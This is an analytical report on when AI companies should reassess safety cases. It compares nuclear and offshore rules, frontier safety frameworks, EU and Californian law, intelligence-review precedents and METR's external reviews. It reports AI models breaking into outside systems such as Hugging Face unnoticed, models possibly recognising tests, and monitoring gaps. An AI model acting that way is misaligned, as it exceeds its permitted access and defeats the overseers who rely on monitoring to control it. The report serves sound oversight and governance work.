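A trigger should also name the assumption in doubt and require reviewers to say whether it is still true. Whether the company followed its process is easier to settle, but a company can honestly answer yes to that when the assumption is no longer true.

### Evidence that the rules prevent accidents

There is very little measured evidence that safety cases or periodic reviews reduce accidents. The UK government's *UK sixth National Report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* claims that the country's nuclear licensing regime "has proved to be effective" and credits periodic reviews with years of monitoring and improvement. But the government has an interest in judging its own system favourably, and Britain has had too few serious nuclear accidents to measure a change in their frequency.

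In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and in the early 1990s Britain began to require offshore safety cases. It has not had an offshore disaster on that scale since. This is encouraging, but if such a disaster would have happened about once every 20 years under the old system, there would be a 22 per cent chance of 30 years without one even if safety cases had achieved nothing. Operators also improved their equipment and emergency procedures after Piper Alpha, so any improvement in safety cannot be credited to safety cases alone.

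Leaks of oil and gas would be a better measure than disasters because they are much more common, and the offshore regulator keeps a database of them. But every installation must have a safety case, so researchers have no comparable group without one, and changes in equipment, production and reporting also affect the number of leaks. Researchers could compare leaks at each installation before and after its five-yearly review, since reviews fall in different years. That would test the reviews, but not the wider system of safety cases.

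American nuclear contractors have to send the Department of Energy an annual summary of their determinations under its rule. These summaries could show how often contractors question their analyses, but not how many accidents they avoid by doing so. The argument for reassessment triggers relies mainly on examples and on the plausible claim that people fix more problems when they have to look for them.

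### Software that changes every month

These rules assume that the system stays much the same between reviews. If a company replaces its AI model every month, it will release 60 versions between two offshore-style reviews. If approval took three months, newer models would be ready before the one under examination was approved. The definition of a material change is more useful because it depends on whether the basis for accepting the safety case has changed. A new version that leaves that basis intact could go ahead without a full review.

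Even the Department of Energy's rule is slow by this standard. Its first three periods add up to 44 days, by which time the company may have replaced the model in question. If the restriction applies only to the old version, it ends when that version is withdrawn, even though the new one relies on the same doubtful assumption. An AI company would need to tie the restriction to the assumption and the kind of use, so that it covers every later model until someone resolves the doubt.

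Interim reviews are easier to adapt because ONR allows their timing to depend on how many changes have accumulated. Marlow, the fictional company with the coding agent, could review its safety case after every third model or every six months, whichever comes first, and examine the combined effect of the updates since the last review.

The Department of Energy warns contractors that a conclusion about one facility generally does not apply to another. Findings about an AI model apply more widely because its copies are identical and share any weakness, although their tools and permissions may differ. A company therefore has to treat a finding from one customer that contradicts the safety case as applying to every customer.

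The same uniformity makes it quicker to put a model into a safe condition. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict every copy within hours. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people have copies that the company cannot recall. It then has no equivalent of shutting down the plant, so it has to test its most important assumptions before publishing the weights.

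## Triggers for reassessment in AI companies' frameworks and in law

AI companies set most of their own triggers for reassessment, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. A framework describes how a company looks for catastrophic risks, what it will do about them and who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise a new assessment when a model becomes much more capable. They promise less when evidence contradicts the safety case of a model already in use, and the law fills only part of that gap.

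### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, also requires a separate analysis between reports in two situations. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model analysed so far. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

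If Anthropic discovers that a model it has already analysed behaves worse than expected, neither rule applies, and the company can wait for its next regular report. The break-ins by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 came to light after Anthropic had released both models, so the policy does not appear to have required an early update. Anthropic does have to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described earlier, which would cover a failure like the missing biological-weapons filters, but that disclosure can generally wait for the next report too.

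OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also applies to changes in how people use an existing model. For instance, letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights requires a new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies. This resembles the offshore industry's rule on material changes. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it has to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for this review, though it provides a fast track for urgent cases.

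A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and California. It comes closest to making contrary findings a trigger for reassessment. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, much as the fictional company Marlow did in its assumption register.

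| Framework | Regular review | What prompts an earlier one | Who decides | Restrictions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Risk report every three to six months | A much more capable public model, or an internal model with much greater risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None required |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Review of the framework at least once a year | A deployment that existing reports do not cover, or signs that safeguards are failing | The chief executive or a delegate, but the board can reverse the decision | No release at the "High" level, and no further development at "Critical", until safeguards are adequate |
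| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Decision every six months on updating the reports for its most capable models | Reasonable grounds to doubt the basis for accepting the risks | Not specified for updates | None specified during an update |

Under Google DeepMind's framework, reassessment depends mainly on capability. The tracked capability levels added in April would detect a model that suddenly became better at stealth, but not evidence that a model was misusing abilities it already had.

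Anthropic's policy has no general duty to restrict a model during a reassessment. It commits Anthropic to delaying development or deployment if the company has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

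That is a coherent reason for not promising a long halt, but a weaker one for having no rule on short restrictions, since withdrawing a model from one risky use for a week would give competitors very little advantage. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but that does not commit it to pausing.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in use

The *Preparedness Framework* sets the strictest consequence for reaching a trigger. If a model reaches the Critical level in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a suitable standard. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

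In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of its safety framework for Astra, a forthcoming model. It was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra, along with about two weeks of training to prepare models for deployment, and put its largest training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had rated at that level.

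This is good evidence that a written threshold can affect what a company does. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, as American nuclear contractors must when they discover a possible flaw in their analysis. It also assessed Astra against the definition in the document it had published in April 2025, even though it was about to replace that document.

A trigger based on capability fails, however, if the company misjudges capability. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost. The new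 rule still depends on an estimate of capability, so a model could go unmonitored if OpenAI wrongly judges it less capable than Sol.

OpenAI has since proposed an earlier trigger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI adopts such a rule, staff will have to reconsider the safety argument before a model is finished, when changing the training is still fairly easy.

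### Duties under European and American law

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models by signing the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's duty to update a report when the report's basis no longer holds comes from this code. A company that concludes the risks are no longer acceptable must respond, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. The code does not automatically restrict the model while the company is still deciding.

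The code also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, with three exceptions that OpenAI repeats in its framework. No update is necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer when compared with a suitable reference model. The first exception suits contrary findings poorly, because a model can turn out to be more dangerous than people thought without having changed. The second would often apply to a company that released a more capable model every month. When an exception applies, reassessment depends on someone deciding that the basis for accepting the risk has been undermined.

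| Law | Regular review | Deadline for first reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model report every six months, with exceptions | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Framework every year | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
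| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework every year | 72 hours |

These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so, like OpenAI's own reporting targets, they don't speed up detection. They also concern notifying the authorities, so a company can meet them without checking whether its safety case is still sound.

California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what would count against a safety case. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July break-ins probably fell outside the definition, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments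 of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which gives officials another chance to notice a change.

SB 53 also makes a company's own promises enforceable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to make them vague. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework SB 53 requires. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its other framework, so it may be harder to enforce.

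According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law by early December 2026.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

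Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for updating its risk modelling with risks discovered after deployment. A company with a low score might well detect and fix a new kind of misbehaviour, but its framework gives little assurance that anyone would then check whether the original analysis had missed anything else.

The overall scores were low too. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This worsens the problem with feedback, because a company can only revise its risk model in response to dangers it has noticed.

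Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. They accept that such flexibility may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. But an outsider reading "may consider pausing" can't predict what the company will do, or show afterwards that it broke a promise.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and they involve some subjective judgement. Some are also out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later and Google DeepMind added its tracked capability levels in April. The study is better evidence of how little companies had committed to in 2025 than of how they compare today.

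### The coverage date

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy introduced a "coverage date" for risk reports. A report describes the company's models and activities as of that date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It may include newer information, but Anthropic does not guarantee that this will be complete.

The August 2026 report used the full 30-day allowance. It appeared on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15, one week after the new rule took effect. During the 30 days that the report did not have to cover, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found its own first three cases, and the British AI Security Institute reported its incident.

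Anthropic said it wanted risk reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each new model, and to stay useful for several months. This would be easier if authors did not have to add recent developments at short notice. A 30-day limit is also stricter than the company's earlier practice, since much of the evidence in its 2025 pilot report was at least ten weeks old. The timing looks like bad luck, because Anthropic adopted the rule two weeks before it knew about any of the break-ins.

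Anthropic still raised its rating for misalignment in response to the incidents, but the rule allowed it to publish the new rating with arguments that nobody had yet checked against the new evidence. Anything Anthropic learned on July 16 might not appear in a full risk report until mid-February 2027, seven months later.

Anthropic's explanation supports a cut-off for describing its own activities, but not for contrary findings. Its activities, such as which models its staff use and which safeguards are running, change constantly, so a description has to stop somewhere. The break-ins of January and April, however, happened well before July 15 and were only discovered later.

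A report could therefore describe models and safeguards as of one date and list known contrary findings as of a later date, a day or two before publication. The list would include findings the company had not finished investigating, along with the claims they might affect.

### Thresholds reworded as models approached them

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the thresholds and standards in its policy, and some of the changes came when its models were close to them.

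| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own now prompts more testing, where it used to trigger stricter safeguards. | At the level first considered, the ability did not call for those safeguards. |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders. | The relevant threats depend little on the few employees able to steal a model. |
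| April 2026 | "Doubling" the pace of AI progress refers to capabilities, not researchers' productivity. | Readers had found the wording ambiguous. |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not cross the automated-research threshold. | The threshold is for the onset of dramatic self-improvement. |

The automated-research threshold changed most. In 2025 its lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. The threshold in version 3.4 is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably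 because of automated research.

"Dramatically" here means at twice the usual pace. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two of those years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the actual pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

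Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI models doing research kept it at ninefold. The models have then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without them, but they have not crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the trend may well continue in this case instead of accelerating. But even if progress is steady, a misaligned model that does half of a company's research has plenty of opportunity to tamper with its successors. Anthropic's policy does treat misalignment in high-stakes settings as a separate threshold.

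A good defence of the February rewrite is that it makes the duty to reassess more reliable. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a full argument about misalignment only after a model crossed the research threshold, and the company could no longer judge with confidence whether a model had done so. Now it has to publish risk reports on a fixed schedule, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

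The wording still matters because a higher threshold delays the other consequences of crossing it. Once the threshold is crossed, an outside review becomes compulsory if the public report has significant redactions, and Anthropic's commitments about delaying development start to apply.

Critics of the 2024 version had already objected that it fixed almost nothing in advance and left the judgement to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI worries that other companies will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. Stelling and colleagues complain that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening when companies don't publish and justify their changes. Anthropic does publish a log of its changes with reasons,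 which makes them easy to criticise.

A company's stated reasons for rewording a threshold can't alone establish whether the change was convenient for it. The company could also assess its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the results match, the change made no immediate difference. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company should have to meet the old obligations for that model and apply the new wording only to later models.

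### Telling a binding trigger from a discretionary one

Readers can use the questions below to judge how much freedom a trigger leaves to the company that wrote it. The table applies them to Anthropic's rule on riskier internal models and OpenAI's rule on updating model reports.

| Question | Anthropic: riskier internal model | OpenAI: basis for accepting risk undermined |
|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider tell that the condition has occurred? | No. Anthropic judges whether the risks are "significantly" greater. | Partly. An incident may be public, but OpenAI judges what it undermines. |
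| Does it cover new evidence about a model already analysed? | No | Yes |
| Must the company then act? | Yes | Mostly. It updates the report "as appropriate". |
| Is there a deadline? | 30 days from Anthropic's own determination | None in the framework |
| Does anyone outside management have to agree? | No | Not specified |
| Does the rule restrict use meanwhile? | No | No |
| Is there a penalty for ignoring it? | None in the policy, though a third party reviews compliance about once a year | Possibly, under EU or California law |

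Anthropic's rule has a firm 30-day deadline, but the 30 days begin only when the company decides they should. OpenAI's rule covers the right kind of evidence, but the company could take months to make an update without clearly breaking the rule.

Marlow could avoid both problems with a rule like this: "If the agent takes an unauthorised action on a system outside the company, the head of agent monitoring will state in writing, within seven days of the action, which assumptions it affects and whether each still holds." Anyone with access to the logs could check whether such an action had occurred and whether the statement was on time. Marlow would break the rule whenever its monitors took more than a week to notice an action, and it would learn from each such breach that its monitoring was too slow.

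## Who should reassess: assigned critics, rival teams and outside reviewers

Marlow's rule gives the head of agent monitoring seven days to state which assumptions an unauthorised action affects. That person owns some of those assumptions and will have to explain the most if one is false. Marlow could instead give the job to an employee whose role is to object, a second team that works separately, an outside organisation, or an AI model. Governments and AI companies have tried all of these.

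### Israel's devil's advocates

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli Military Intelligence set up a review unit, often known as the devil's advocate office. Its Aramaic nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, means roughly "the opposite is likely". In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Military Intelligence's research division, says the unit's experienced officers criticise the analysts' work and write papers that argue against it. They also examine sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Their memos go straight to the head of Military Intelligence and the main decision-makers, so a superior can't hold them back, as Lieutenant Siman-Tov's superior did with his in 1973. But the unit has no power to withdraw an estimate.

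Little is publicly known about what the unit wrote before October 2023. Israeli press accounts say its head wrote papers in the preceding weeks that questioned whether Hamas was still deterred, but it is unclear who in the leadership read them closely. The army continued to assume that Hamas did not want a large war.

One reason to discount such papers is that readers know the unit's job is to object. Suppose an assigned critic objects to every estimate, sound or not. The objection then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's confidence in the estimate. Suppose instead that an ordinary analyst objects to 5 per cent of sound estimates and 40 per cent of unsound ones. That objection has a ratio of 8, enough to lower a reader's confidence in an estimate from 95 to about 70 per cent before the reader has looked at the reasons. The assigned critic's reasons may be just as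 good, but somebody has to study them to find out.

V., the Unit 8200 officer who insisted that Hamas's plan was real, was an ordinary analyst in this sense. She believed what she wrote, but she lacked the review unit's access to senior people. The intelligence officer of a single division dismissed her warning.

### Sincere and role-played dissent

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who faced a sincere dissenter with people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions. Role-played dissent worked less well even when the others knew the devil's advocate really held the view. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

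Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found something similar in a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. They measured how much each group sought information that supported its preferred option. A member who really preferred a different option reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Assigned critics can still help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. Schwenk and Nemeth can both be right, because Schwenk compared assigned critics with having no critic, while Nemeth compared them with sincere critics.

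The experiments also don't test the main reason to appoint a critic, which is that some sincere dissenters will keep quiet unless dissent is part of their job. A participant who disagrees with strangers for an hour risks very little, whereas an engineer who delays a product may damage their career. Marlow could therefore ask its staff privately how confident they are in each assumption, and appoint someone whose confidence is low. The critic should also state how likely they think the assumption is to be false, so that readers can tell a serious objection from one raised only because the job requires it.

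### Several agencies instead of one

The Agranat Commission wanted the Israeli government to have more than one source of intelligence estimates, so it recommended stronger research at the Foreign Ministry and a research unit in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. In 1973 such a unit might have told the government that war was likely while Military Intelligence was still reporting a "low probability" of war.

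Adding teams helps less if they rely on the same sources. Suppose each of three teams has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that an assumption is false. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 66 per cent. If instead the evidence misleads every team half the time, and each team has an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing the other half, each still notices 30 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that at least one does falls to 47 per cent.

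Something like this happened before the Hamas attack of 2023. Shin Bet and Military Intelligence were separate organisations with separate sources, but both believed that Hamas was deterred, and both found innocent explanations for the signs the night before. Dividing the work also meant that no single authority saw all the information. Marlow would gain little from a second team that reads the same monitoring summaries as the first. It should give the second team the logs and ask for a conclusion before showing it the existing safety case.

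### Team B

In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts write their own assessments of Soviet strategic forces, using the same secret material as the agency's analysts. Presidential advisers had pressed for this because they suspected the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some reason to, since American estimates of Soviet long-range missiles had repeatedly been too low in the 1960s.

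The outsiders became known as Team B. The historian Richard Pipes led their best-known panel, which studied Soviet aims. Its members already took a darker view of those aims than the CIA did. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It also accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. That criticism was reasonable to raise, because a similar assumption had misled the CIA about Cuba in 1962.

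The panel's forecasts were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a working way to detect submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one. Analysts made the same mistake of discounting a lack of evidence when they assessed Iraq in 2002.

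Team B still had an effect, and the CIA's own estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's forecasts from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise, so Team B was pushing towards a larger error. A panel of pessimists would probably have raised the alarm whether or not the CIA was wrong, which makes the alarm weak evidence. A company that recruits a rival team should include both people who think the safety case is too cautious and people who think it is too lenient.

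### What METR's reviews changed

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with the company's rating every time but objected to parts of the argument.

| Review | METR's main objection | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: pilot report on Opus 4 | The model might reason about misaligned goals without its being obvious. | Revised the draft and answered questions |
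| March 2026: sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The alignment assessment might miss misbehaviour. | Revised the text during the review |
| May 2026: automated research | The evidence did not support "very low". | Was expected to correct its account of a survey |
| October 2026: misalignment | The method behind the rating was questionable. | Redacted nothing |
| November 2026: automated research | Models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. | Redacted most of the key evidence in a related assessment |

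During the first review, METR's list of problems shrank from 23 to 12. This only roughly measures how much the text improved, because METR added some problems along the way and Anthropic resolved some of the old ones in conversation. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It also recommended that Anthropic specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what could change the conclusion, which an assumption register would also tell them.

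In METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, the main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, and METR suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected, partly because the model might recognise tests. The July break-ins revealed behaviour that Anthropic's audits had missed.

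But METR also said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January, and the transcript was still unread in Anthropic's logs. METR's statement about public use was still true, because the break-in happened during a test. METR had seen five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic couldn't tell it about an incident that nobody had noticed.

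### A survey that could not support "very low"

In May, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Most of the company's standard tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so the result would have been the same if all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent.

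Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also noted that Anthropic had told employees in the survey's introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model met the threshold, and had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

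METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that anticipated Anthropic's correction of the miscounted answer. The correction resolved two of the problems METR had listed but not the larger one, which was that 15 answers of "below 50 per cent" don't establish that a risk is very low. METR accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

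If Anthropic reuses the survey in its next report, for a stronger model, METR's outside evidence about Opus 4.6 will no longer help. The review was also slow compared with the pace of releases. METR received the supporting material on March 6 and published its review on May 8. In between, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### How close to double?

METR had much better access for its next assessment of automated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for over eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about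 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August its public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and nobody can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the uncertainty is this large. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

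METR therefore thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a November post, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writing that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that has happened. METR can publish its disagreement but can't make them reconsider.

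Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was assessing. METR was allowed to list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

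A government body could see the evidence behind the redactions without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, though he would rather have a heavily redacted assessment than none.

Outside reviewers can also test an assumption directly. METR's *Updates* lists a March 2026 exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research. Such attacks test whether monitoring would catch sabotage better than reviewing the argument that it would.

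### Reviewers inside the building

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access, which is that evaluators who see only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. They also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model, or how staff respond to a warning.

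Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The company said evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed a month later with pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

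| | METR's earlier reviews (May and October 20, 2026) | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The report, in May with supporting documents and answers | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Limited to an agreed subject |
| Length | Weeks to months | Described as ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Can the company block publication? | Yes, though it did not | No | The assessors publish independently. |
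| Can it redact or delay? | It could redact. | It can require narrow redactions. | It can redact confidential information and request delays. |

The largest change is that Anthropic can't veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues had to give the company a veto for their October review, and METR had said in May that it wanted to move to terms that allowed only redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company can't stop the six METR employees from publishing their conclusions about safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, and can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

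OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment tests. An evaluator who finds a lead outside the agreed scope may be unable to follow it, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for changing the scope and resolving disputes.

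NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This places little burden on OpenAI and lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problems or was unable to look for them.

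### Do these reviewers depend on the company?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside.

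*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, states that METR had not intended to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Money is probably a smaller problem than access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it could survive without Anthropic's goodwill. But it acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and without that goodwill it could no longer do this work at Anthropic.

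The record so far counts against the strongest form of the objection. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and the company gave it more access in August and again in October. But METR has agreed with the overall rating in all five reviews, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who rejected one. The five agreements are also little evidence of whether the ratings were right or METR was reluctant to go further. A law that guaranteed evaluators' access would remove much of this doubt. Until such a law exists, a company could promise in writing not to end an evaluator's access for, say, a year after a critical finding.

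### Asking an AI model

Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the draft of its August risk report. The model had access to internal messages, so it could report a disagreement that no outside reader could have known about. According to The Next Web, the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

That disagreement is itself useful evidence. A single rating can hide such a split, as Israel's agreed estimate did in 1973, but the model's review revealed this one.

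Judging whether a report's argument is sound is different from checking the report against a company's records. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to judging arguments, by asking models to choose between AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs and comparing their choices with experts' judgements. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of pairs (about 55), against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Someone guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4 per cent of the time. Since this was the best of several models, even its small advantage over guessing is uncertain.

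Newer models have not clearly improved. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, the models she tried scored near or below chance. The test involved choosing between research proposals, which is different from assessing a safety case, and even the experts often disagreed. Still, these results are a reason to use models to find omissions and contradictions that a person can verify, rather than to decide whether an assumption still holds.

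An AI reviewer adds little independence if it shares the weaknesses of the model under review. Marlow should use a model from another developer where possible, and test it on old reports with known mistakes before relying on it.

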